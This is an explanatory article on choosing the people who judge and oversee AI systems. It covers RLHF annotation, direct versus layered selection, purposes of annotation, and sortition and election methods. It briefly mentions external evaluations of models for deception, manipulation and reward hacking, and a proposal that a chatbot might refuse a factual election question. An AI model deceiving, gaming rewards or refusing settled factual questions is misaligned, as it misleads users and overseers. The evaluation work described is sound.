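# Choosing the people who judge and oversee AI: direct and layered selection

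## Who judges AI systems, and how they can be chosen

People judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems from early training to everyday use. While a company trains a model, paid workers compare its answers and mark the better ones. Specialists, some from outside the company, test what the model can do and how it behaves. Once an organisation starts using the system, someone may be responsible for monitoring it and stepping in when it goes wrong. "Evaluator" is a general term for anyone who judges an AI system's outputs, behaviour or safety.

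A company can hire the people who evaluate its AI systems, a public body can appoint them, and in principle the people whom a system affects could elect them. Another option is to choose an intermediate body that then picks the evaluators. Countries have long faced the same decision over judges and regulators, whom voters elect in some places and officials appoint in others. In AI the decision affects unusually many people, because a fairly small group of paid workers can change how a system answers everyone who uses it.

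### Three jobs

An annotator is an evaluator whose ratings a company uses to train a model. In a typical task, the annotator reads two replies to a user's message, marks the better one, then moves on to the next pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives two possible replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The gentler one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run before resting.

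An outside evaluator tests a model, or the company behind it, and reports the findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such evaluation, which the research organisation agreed to carry out in November 2026. Its staff were to spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reviewing the company's tests of its own models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score through a trick that defeats the purpose of the task). *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Other evaluations cover several companies at once, such as the one for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Each participating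 developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

An overseer has the authority to stop, correct or approve an AI system or its developer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that helps a worker with assembly, whose overseer might need a stop button or a manual control. The paper argues that overseers reduce risk only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to prevent harm. Someone with a broken stop button lacks the first of these. The power to change what happens separates overseers from annotators and outside evaluators, who deliver verdicts for other people to act on. A board of directors that can block the release of a model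 is also an overseer, although it supervises a company and may never operate the model itself.

### How annotators' verdicts enter a model

An outside evaluator's report changes a model only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Annotators' verdicts affect a model more mechanically, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first training, on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert's book, such a model is asked who was president of the United States in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with text about senators, gambling law and the calendar. RLHF is one of the later training stages that turn such a model into an assistant, and it has four steps.

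1. Compare. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the one he or she prefers. Some companies also ask how strong the preference is. Annotators in an early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale, although Anthropic kept only the direction of each preference when it trained on the results. The preferred answer need not be correct. It only has to be better than its rival.

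2. Aggregate. Annotators disagree, so the company has to combine their verdicts. In the usual procedure nobody counts votes: the company pools all the comparisons in one dataset and leaves the disagreements to the arithmetic of step 3. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, regard this as an opaque or flawed way of combining preferences. They work from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and propose that a jury should rank the same answers and that an explicit voting rule should merge the rankings.

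3. Fit a reward model. A reward model is a second model, usually a language model with a small addition, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on *d*, the score of A minus the score of B:

   P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The company adjusts the reward model until its scores make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

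4. Train against it. The original model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores are only a stand-in for what people want, so developers also limit how far the model may drift in pursuit of them.

The two replies to the panicking user show how this works when annotators disagree. If three in four annotators prefer the gentle reply, the scores that best fit this pair alone differ by about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), since a gap of that size gives a 75% chance that an annotator prefers the gentle reply. The dissenting quarter makes the gap smaller, but the gentle reply still scores higher, so step 4 pushes the model towards gentleness with every user. If the company had hired a group in which three in four preferred bluntness, the same method would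 have pushed the model towards bluntness.

The annotators' peculiarities can also affect conversations quite unlike the ones they judged. In an election, every voter can see the full list of candidates. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that each annotator sees only a few of the possible answers, that at most a few annotators see any given answer, and that the reward model must still score answers no annotator has seen. It compares this to an election whose result has to rate future candidates as well as present ones.

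AI systems now do much of the comparing. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one by a leading model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgments are consistent but more biased. The leading companies do not publish how they mix the two, though Lambert says they still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. AI feedback does not remove the problem of choosing people. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, and Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone must still decide who has a say in the list.

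### Direct and layered selection

Selection is direct when the people or organisation with the original right to choose pick the evaluators or overseers themselves. It is layered when they choose an intermediate body, which then picks the evaluators or overseers, or chooses another body to do so. Any person or body that chooses is a selector.

Annotators can be chosen through direct or layered selection. A company that wants comparisons can select annotators directly by advertising for them, testing the applicants and employing those who pass. Perhaps more often, it signs a contract with a data vendor, a firm that recruits and manages annotators for many clients. The company and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the comparisons then arrive in weekly batches. Lambert describes six weeks as a typical length for such a contract. The annotators do the same work in both cases, but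 under the contract the company selects only the vendor, and the vendor selects the annotators.

Tests, lotteries, votes and appointments can be used at any level, so knowing that someone was elected or appointed does not settle whether the selection was direct or layered. An arrangement can also mix the two. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose four outside organisations to assess its models and in many cases also approves each member of their teams. An organisation that needs such approval has only part of a selector's power. Finding out who has final approval of each person is more useful for classifying an arrangement like this than counting the organisations in the chain.

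### Grouped voting is something else

Grouped voting is easy to confuse with layered selection because both have levels. In grouped voting, an organiser combines the votes within each group and then combines the group results. These levels are steps in counting the votes and don't change who judges.

The way votes are counted can change the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C. One common voting rule puts A first, another puts B first and a third puts C first, all from the same ballots. Grouping voters can also change the result. Suppose nine annotators compare answers A and B in three groups of three. Two groups split two to one for A, and the third is unanimous for B. A wins two to one if each group gets one vote, but B wins five to four if each annotator does.

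In layered selection, the same nine people would choose three specialists to compare the answers for them. The outcome would then depend on what the specialists, rather than the nine, think of the answers, and on how well the nine can recognise a good specialist. This raises a problem that grouped voting does not have.

Results about grouped voting do not carry over to layered selection, or vice versa. Mathematical results on grouped voting typically take as given the voters and their competence (each voter's probability of giving the correct verdict on a question that has one), and show how much information the counting loses. Layered selection changes who votes, so competence may rise or fall, and no theorem about counting can determine which. Even if a committee picked better evaluators than the public does, that would be no reason to count those evaluators' votes in groups.

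The jury proposal of Conitzer and colleagues illustrates the difference. Each jury merges its members' rankings into one, and the reward model is then fitted to the merged rankings of many juries. This is close to grouped voting, although the juries rank answers to different prompts. The proposal leaves open how to choose the jurors.

### The options for choosing annotators

Conitzer and colleagues discuss that choice separately. They start from what they call the stakeholder population, those whom an AI system will affect and whose preferences should ideally count. Some members, such as small children and animals, cannot easily state their preferences and may need others to represent them. A company that cannot ask everyone has to ask a smaller group, and Conitzer and colleagues name three ways to form one.

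- A representative sample. The organiser picks a subset of stakeholders whose feedback should lead to roughly the same model as feedback from the whole population would. The authors point to research on citizens' assemblies, whose organisers often use sortition, that is, selection by lot, usually with quotas.
- Elected representatives. Stakeholders vote for the people who will give feedback, for example under a proportional rule, which gives sizeable minorities their share of the seats.
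- Delegation that can be passed on. Each stakeholder may hand the right to give feedback to someone else, who may hand it on again. The name for this in political theory is liquid democracy.

Some methods on the list can be either direct or layered. Election is direct if the elected representatives compare answers themselves, and layered if they appoint annotators to do it. With delegation, the number of layers can differ between stakeholders. A person who names a delegate has chosen an evaluator directly, but if the delegate passes the right to a colleague, the delegate becomes an intermediate selector. Sampling is direct if those with the right to choose run the draw themselves, and layered if they choose another body to run it.

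In practice, the projects that Conitzer and colleagues cite found their annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, through the freelance site Upwork, through vendors such as Scale AI and Lionbridge, or on platforms built for a single study. Choosing annotators by availability and price can fill a pool, but it gives them no mandate from anyone the model will affect. Conitzer and colleagues think this part of the process needs much deeper discussion.

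### The main case for each

The case for direct selection is that each additional selector adds another place where the choice can go wrong. If each selection step had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, a two-step process would fail about one time in five. Some failures are ordinary, such as a vendor not delivering. Lambert reports, without giving figures, that data vendors repeatedly delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. The more serious worry is capture, in which the party being judged, or a faction, gains control of an intermediate body. A small committee is easier to capture than a large electorate. Direct selection also makes it clear who is responsible. A company that hired its own annotators cannot blame a vendor for careless ratings, and voters who chose an overseer themselves know whose decision it was.

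One argument for layered selection is that a small body with a budget can interview candidates, read their earlier work and check their ties to the company under review, which a large public cannot do. Even governments may prefer to delegate. When the United States AI Safety Institute, a government body, chose the vendor Scale AI to help test models, Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities of their own, though the firm had an obvious interest in saying so. Layered selection also allows people to have a say without needing expertise. Someone whose university application is processed by an AI system has good reason to want a say in how it treats applicants, but may not know which specialists could find its faults. That person can help choose the selectors, or set their instructions,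 and leave them to find the specialists.

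## Deciding what the evaluators' judgement is for

Whoever chooses evaluators must first know what their verdicts are for. A company that wants annotators to apply its own rules needs different people from a company that wants to find out what the public thinks. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. Annotators can extend the judgement of the system's designers to cases the designers have no time to consider, supply evidence, or hold authority, as representatives of the public, over how the system behaves.

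The difference is clearest when a designer thinks an annotator's verdict is wrong. If the annotator is there to extend the designer's judgement, the designer can overrule the verdict. If the annotator supplies evidence, the designer should treat the verdict as a reason to doubt her own view, although she may still reject it. If the annotator has authority, the designer has a reason to follow the verdict even if she is still sure it is wrong.

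Companies seldom state which of these purposes they have in mind. Coyne argues that they should, because the purpose affects whom to select, how to word the instructions, how to check the work and how to combine verdicts when annotators disagree.

### Extending the designers' judgement

When the purpose is to extend the designers' judgement, the best annotators are those who most reliably answer as the designers would. A company can find them by testing applicants on examples its staff have already judged, and it has good reason to drop annotators who keep diverging from the staff's answers. The instructions should point to the company's standards, with questions such as "Which best fits company policy?" Staff can check the work with gold questions, which are test items whose answers they have fixed in advance. When annotators disagree, a simple yes-or-no result is usually enough, because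 they are all trying to match the same standards and the company can treat disagreement as noise.

On this view, calling the annotators unrepresentative is not a criticism, because Coyne expects people who judge as the designers do to resemble the designers. Whether a company should extend its own judgement is a separate question.

### Supplying evidence

Evidence can be about facts or about the public's views, and the two call for different people.

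Whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine is a question of fact, so the company should look for annotators who know about medicines and may exclude those who don't. It can ask them, "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" Agreement between annotators is a useful check, since people judging the same fact should tend to agree. A majority vote is also defensible, because a majority of independent judges, each right more often than not, is more likely to be right than one of them alone.

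Evaluators can have relevant knowledge without a qualification. Coyne thinks evidence about harm requires annotators from a wide range of backgrounds, though not necessarily in proportion to the population, because outsiders may fail to foresee how an answer would harm a particular group. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, give an example from primatology. Explanations of primate hierarchies concentrated on males until more women entered the field and noticed the active role of females. The paper adds that individual evaluators need not be balanced, because a group with clear and differing positions can produce a balanced result.

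Whether a tone is culturally appropriate depends on what some community thinks. To find out, a company can recruit a representative pool, whose members need no more expertise than poll respondents. It could instead recruit a few people who are good at predicting what others think and ask them, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" Coyne advises against gold questions and agreement statistics for this purpose, because annotators should disagree when the public does. That advice suits the representative pool better than the predictors, whose answers the company could check against a survey. When it combines the verdicts, the company should record the percentage on each side, because a majority vote would hide the difference between a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split.

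### Holding authority

Annotators with authority give designers a reason to follow their judgements because of who the annotators are, whether or not they are likely to be right. They can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions always matter to the developer. But a panel can decide what "harmful" means only within reasonable readings of the word.

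Taking a job as an annotator does not by itself give someone this standing. Coyne suggests two conditions: the annotators must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the company must agree to give them authority over it. The instructions should make clear that the annotators are deciding something, for instance by asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all. Gold questions and agreement statistics are again inappropriate, since an annotator who dissents, like a dissenting legislator, is not doing the job badly. Combining the verdicts becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual default, but fairness may require giving extra weight to a minority that would otherwise lose every vote.

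One objection is that annotators cannot have any independent authority, because the company pays them, writes the questions and chooses the counting rule. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then keep their distance, and that a company could do the same. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but it also sets a demanding test, which a company fails if it can drop annotators whose verdicts it dislikes.

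### One answer, different judges

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the words of a popular song, and the answer repeats a slur from the lyrics. The company wants to know whether the answer is offensive.

- For extension, it picks people whose past verdicts matched those of its staff, and asks them whether the answer breaks company policy. If the policy allows quotation, a good annotator accepts the answer, whatever he or she feels about the word.
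- For evidence about facts, it picks people with relevant knowledge, such as members of the group that the slur targets or scholars who have studied its use. Coyne himself thinks that there is no objective fact about offensiveness, but a company might still want to know a related fact, such as how much distress the word causes.
- For evidence about the public's views, it picks a sample of the public, or people who predict public opinion well. It might learn that 60% of people find the answer offensive.
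- For authority, it has a panel drawn by lot and asks whether the chatbot should be able to give the answer. The panel might allow it even though most members find the word offensive, perhaps because they think people should be able to look up lyrics.

The sample and the panel could even be the same people, but the company could replace the sample with skilled predictors and lose nothing if their predictions were accurate. It could not replace the panel this way, because the panel's standing does not depend on accuracy. Coyne's own choice for offensive lyrics is evidence about the public's views.

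### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose annotators in 2022

Two papers from 2022 explain in some detail how a company selected its annotators, and Coyne assigns the papers to different purposes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a four-part screening process.

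1. Applicants flagged sensitive material, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
2. Applicants ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Applicants wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. Applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria.

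The final choice of contractors was subjective, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 for the writing. Coyne classes this as extension, and the researchers nearly said so when they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They did not claim that they or their contractors were the right people to ask.

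The annotators screened for agreement with the researchers agreed with each other less often (72.6% of the time) than a second group from the same vendors that took no screening test (77.3%). OpenAI had hired the second group to see whether other people would also like the model's answers, so the comparison is not a proper experiment on screening.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a different approach at Anthropic. The company invited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, then looked closely at the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data. It selected mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, because the researchers conjectured that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to check. The researchers did not filter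 on agreement, although they banned a few people for very poor work, and they largely let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Coyne classes this as evidence, partly because the researchers hoped to benefit from the wisdom of a diverse crowd.

When the researchers later compared verdicts, they agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Coin tosses would agree on half of such two-way choices. How bad the figure is depends on what the annotators' judgement is for. If they were meant to extend the researchers' own judgement, 63% would be a failure. If their verdicts were meant as evidence about facts, it would show that somebody was often wrong, but not who. If they were given the authority to decide, the disagreement would hardly matter.

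Coyne's examples of authority include jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method models each annotator in a dataset, and its user decides which groups determine the result and in what proportions. By Coyne's own conditions, it confers authority only if the user picks a representative jury and accepts its verdict.

### What companies disclose now

More recent information about selection is scarce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell to about 41, from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had also changed many indicators. Some indicators covered whether companies disclosed the instructions they gave to people who produced training data, and those people's pay, location and labour protections. No indicator covered how the companies chose these people, so a company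 could get a perfect score without disclosing it.

OpenAI published its screening criteria in 2022, but the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gives the company zero for both instructions and labour practices. The researchers probably did not overlook a document, because OpenAI was one of seven companies out of 13 that submitted their own reports, according to CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The scores concern models from 2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3, so they cannot show what companies have disclosed about their 2026 models.

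### What goes wrong when purposes get mixed

Coyne describes three ways a company can undermine its own annotation. He calls the most general one self-defeat, where parts of the process work against each other. For example, a company might want to learn community standards but remove annotators who disagree with its staff.

Coyne finds mild cases in both 2022 papers. OpenAI mainly wanted annotators who judged as its researchers did, yet it also tested them on sensitive speech and asked which groups' sensitivities they understood, which suggests that it wanted independent evidence. The question about groups is the better example, because the researchers scored the speech test against their own labels, so an applicant who recognised an insult they had missed would have lost marks. In Anthropic's case, Coyne objects to a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, where he says staff discussed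 hard cases with annotators and so diluted their independent judgement. This example is doubtful, because Bai and colleagues present the channel as a way to make sure that pay was fair and to hear about problems.

Fragmentation occurs when the instructions leave it unclear whose standard annotators should apply. Some then guess at company policy, while others apply their own standards or what they take to be the public's. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to make sure that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless. His criticism is a little harsh, since OpenAI defined each word at length. But for borderline cases it told annotators to consider which answer they would rather receive themselves, which again makes their own preferences part of the standard. Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why annotators often agree so little, though he has no experimental evidence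 for this.

Misattribution occurs when a company's public account of its annotation does not match what it does. For example, a company might remove panel members who disagree with its staff, then announce that a representative panel decided what its chatbot may say. Coyne considers this particularly serious because the panel then seems responsible for harmful answers while the company keeps control.

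Evaluators' judgement can sometimes serve more than one purpose. If designers want their system to follow the community's standards, extending their own judgement means finding people who know those standards. Judgement can also serve as both evidence and authority, as with a jury, whose verdicts people may respect both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. But it cannot both extend the designers' judgement and carry authority, since selecting people for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority depends on.

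### Matching the purpose to the question

Coyne mainly advises splitting annotation into separate qualities and choosing a purpose for each. For factual accuracy, annotators' judgements should serve as evidence about the facts. Extension can work for style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because there is no factual answer and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Extension also keeps responsibility clearly with the company. Authority suits political controversies, where decisions by a few designers would lack democratic legitimacy.

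Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the decision to refuse needs democratic input. This is probably his most debatable recommendation, since a panel with that authority could vote to keep the chatbot silent about a question evidence can settle.

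Some experimental evidence supports splitting the task. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. However, the experiment compared ways of asking and did not test whether each quality needs its own kind of annotator. Higher agreement is also an improvement only where annotators ought to agree. Splitting the task still leaves open how much weight each quality should get when they conflict. Coyne answers that this is one more question for which the company must choose a purpose.

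### Does authority need a random or representative pool?

Coyne's condition that annotators with authority must be random or representative is stronger than his argument supports. He lists consent and democratic representation among the grounds that philosophers accept for authority. He insists on a representative pool because annotators have no other grounds to appeal to, since nobody elected them and only the designers consented to their authority. This is a fair description of annotators today, but it isn't a reason not to elect them.

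An elected panel could have a mandate even if its members were older or richer than the voters. The difficulty is deciding who may vote. An election among a chatbot's users would exclude people who are affected by the system but never use it, and so would a lottery among users. Some philosophers whom Coyne cites prefer lotteries to elections for choosing political representatives. Their arguments may make a lottery the better method, but an election could still confer authority.

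The effect of consent depends on who gives it. A company's promise to follow a panel's verdicts gives the company a reason to follow them, whoever sits on the panel. But the promise cannot make the panel a representative of anyone else. The people affected would have to consent to that, and a student whose university application goes through an AI system may have no chance to refuse.

*AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that annotators are unelected and have no mandate, but it bases legitimacy on fair selection and public reasoning rather than on how closely a panel mirrors the population. On that view, a lottery is valuable because it is a fair procedure. An election could be fair too. Whichever method a company uses, the panel has little authority unless the company also commits to accepting verdicts it dislikes.

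### Which ways of choosing fit each purpose

Coyne's three purposes narrow the options, though he does not compare direct and layered selection. The table is an inference from those purposes and from the argument above that an election could confer authority.

| Purpose | Suitable ways of choosing | What an intermediate body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Appointment by the designers, or a test of agreement with them | Recruit annotators using the designers' test, at the risk of misreading what they want |
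| Evidence about facts | A test of knowledge, or appointment for expertise or relevant experience | Find experts whom the company could not recognise or would prefer to avoid |
| Evidence about the public's views | A representative sample, or a test of how well people predict opinion | Draw the sample, as a polling firm does, without favouring any opinion |
| Authority | A lottery, an election, or delegation by the people affected | Run the lottery or election; if it picks the members itself, it needs a mandate of its own |

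Similar reasoning applies to outside evaluators and overseers, whom Coyne does not discuss. Someone who tests a model for deception supplies evidence about a fact, so a company that chose testers because they agreed with its staff would defeat the purpose of testing. An overseer who can block a model's release could use that power as the company's delegate, as an expert or as a representative of the public. Whoever makes the appointment has to decide which role the overseer should have before looking for candidates.

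## Choosing a pool that represents the people affected

A company that wants a representative pool has to decide whom it should represent. Users are the easiest to reach because the company already has their accounts, but sampling only users leaves out people affected by a system they don't use. The company could draw citizens of one country from a census or electoral roll, but many chatbots serve people all over the world. The people a system harms often know most about the harm, but the company may struggle to identify them in advance. A pool drawn from everyone would come closest to the stakeholder population of Conitzer and colleagues, but there is no complete list to draw it from.

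Projects can end up with a narrower population than they set out to represent. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a model on principles from the American public. They recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but not in race, because they relied on a survey company's demographic tools. They also turned away people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore represented only adults who already knew something about AI. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but that figure suggests that the filter could have excluded a large minority.

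Cost sometimes determines who is in the pool. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, notes that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and thinks the likely reason is low labour costs in developing countries.

The wording of a question can also change whom the answers represent. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people judge the safety of AI-generated images, points out that annotators often have to say whether an image would harm "others" without being told who they are, so one annotator may picture the general public and another a particular community. Even a carefully drawn sample may then answer on behalf of people the organiser did not have in mind.

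### Proportion and diversity

A pool is proportional if each group's share of it matches the group's share of the population. It is diverse if it contains people with each relevant background or outlook, whatever their shares. In a proportional pool of 60, a group that makes up 5% of the population has three members. Those three cast 5% of the votes, but they are too few to show reliably what the group thinks. If opinion within the group is evenly split, there is a one-in-four chance that all three will give the same verdict.

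An organiser who wants to learn about the group could recruit 20 of its members and 40 other people. To estimate the view of the whole population, the organiser would then give each of the 20 members' verdicts about a tenth of the weight of each other verdict. Without that correction, the group would have a third of the votes. Matching the population's proportions therefore matters most when the pool measures public opinion or has authority over the system, while diversity matters most when the pool looks for harms that other people might miss.

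### Open recruitment

In open recruitment, the organiser advertises the work and chooses from those who apply. The pool consists of people who saw the advertisement, had the time and found the pay worthwhile. A larger pool does not correct this self-selection. If graduates are a third of the population but twice as likely as others to apply, they will make up about half of the applicants, whether 100 people apply or 100,000.

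In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to talk to language models and rate the answers. They recruited through Prolific, a platform where people sign up for paid studies, and tried to limit self-selection. For the United Kingdom and the United States they recruited 300 people each, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

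### Stratified sampling and sortition

A random draw from the whole population removes self-selection if everyone drawn takes part, but it can still miss a small group. Suppose an organiser draws 60 people at random and a group makes up 5% of the population. The chance that the panel includes nobody from the group is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, and the chance that it includes at most one member is about 19%.

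Stratified sampling prevents this. The organiser divides the population into groups that do not overlap, called strata, and draws a fixed number of people at random from each, so the 5% group always gets its three seats. The method becomes unworkable when the organiser wants to balance many traits at once. Two genders, six age bands, three levels of education, five ethnic groups and four regions make 720 combinations, far more than the 60 seats. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) describes the usual solution, which is to set quotas for single traits or for a few combinations.

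Citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who discuss a public question and recommend a policy, usually combine such quotas with a lottery.

1. The organiser invites thousands of people chosen at random.
2. Those willing to serve join a pool of volunteers and report traits such as age, gender and education.
3. The organiser sets a minimum and a maximum for each trait. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.
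4. An algorithm draws a panel that meets all the quotas.

The quotas make it almost impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of serving. Suppose a panel of two needs one woman and one man, and also one younger and one older person. The volunteers are three younger women, one older woman, one younger man and one older man. The older man can serve with any of the three younger women, and the younger man can serve with the older woman, so only four panels meet the quotas. If the four panels are equally likely, the older man has a 75% chance of serving and the other five volunteers each have a 25% chance. No other lottery gives the least likely volunteer a better chance, because making one of the four panels more likely makes another less likely.

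Real pools allow too many possible panels to list. Older algorithms therefore picked members one at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it didn't control each person's chance of being selected. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm, LEXIMIN, that instead works out a fair lottery over whole panels before drawing one. It makes the lowest chance of any person being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

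To avoid listing every panel that meets the quotas, the algorithm starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for another eligible panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and recalculates. When no other panel would help, the lottery is as fair as the quotas allow, and one random draw picks the panel.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an older algorithm on data from ten real assemblies, five of which appear below.

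| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance of selection | Lowest chance, older algorithm | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In most of the ten assemblies, the older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under the older algorithm than any volunteer had under LEXIMIN.

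LEXIMIN equalises the chances of selection among volunteers, not across the whole population. People without degrees who volunteer for an assembly may differ from those who ignore the invitation, and an education quota cannot correct for that. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, makes a similar criticism, describing quotas as "supposedly" compensating for an unrepresentative pool.

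Researchers also disagree about what a fair lottery should aim for. LEXIMIN protects people with low chances but does not limit high ones, like the older man's 75%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that an algorithm that only limits the highest chances often leaves many people with no chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) drops the goal of equal chances and makes the choice of panel as random as the quotas permit. In effect, every valid panel becomes equally likely, as if the organiser kept drawing random panels until one met the quotas.

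Public trust may depend on whether people can watch the draw. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan et al., 2021) proposes selecting a set of panels in advance and then picking one in a lottery where each has the same chance.

### Proportional election

In an election, the electoral rule largely determines whether a small group wins a seat. Suppose 100,000 voters elect 20 evaluators, and 5,000 of them belong to a group with its own concerns about an AI system. If the organiser creates 20 equal districts with one seat each, and the group is spread evenly, it has 250 of the 5,000 voters in each district. That is far short of a majority, so the group may elect nobody. If all its members lived in one district, it would win that seat easily.

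A proportional rule removes this dependence on geography. All 100,000 voters choose the 20 evaluators together, and under common proportional rules a candidate with more than one twenty-first of the votes is guaranteed a seat, because at most 20 candidates can get that many. One twenty-first of 100,000 is about 4,762, so the group's 5,000 members can be sure of electing an evaluator if they all vote for the same candidate. With only ten seats, a candidate would need more than one eleventh of the votes, about 9,091, to be guaranteed a seat, and the group might again elect nobody.

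Elections still involve self-selection, because people decide whether to stand and whether to vote. Their advantage over a lottery is that voters can pick people whose judgement they trust.

### Delegation

With delegation, nobody has to stand for office, and people who care about the question can keep their vote and take part directly. But a few well-known delegates may collect most of the votes.

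Suppose 30 people in a pool of 100 name a well-known engineer as their delegate and 22 name a journalist. Counting their own votes, the engineer has 31 and the journalist 23. If the journalist then delegates to the engineer, the engineer has 54 votes and can decide every question alone. The journalist's 22 supporters may never have heard of the engineer. The pool also provides fewer separate judgements than its size suggests, because one person now casts 54 of the 100 votes.

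An organiser could cap how many votes a delegate may hold, or tell people who ended up with their vote and let them take it back. A cap overrides some people's choice of delegate, while letting people withdraw their votes helps only those who pay attention. The example shows that votes can accumulate in this way, but not how often they would.

### Effects on verdicts and models

Recruiting a representative pool is worthwhile only if different pools give different results. In the PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 language models by participants' ratings and found that the ranking depended on who took part. PaLM 2, a Google model, was four places lower among participants in the United States than in the whole sample. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation may be chance, because random samples of 100 people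 also produced quite different rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, so some of the differences may reflect what they talked about.

The researchers then simulated giving a small group the power to choose a model for everyone. They drew a sample of participants, found the model it liked best, and checked how the rest of the population had rated that model. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that other people disliked. In the US data, samples of 100 men made worse choices for the population than representative samples of the same size.

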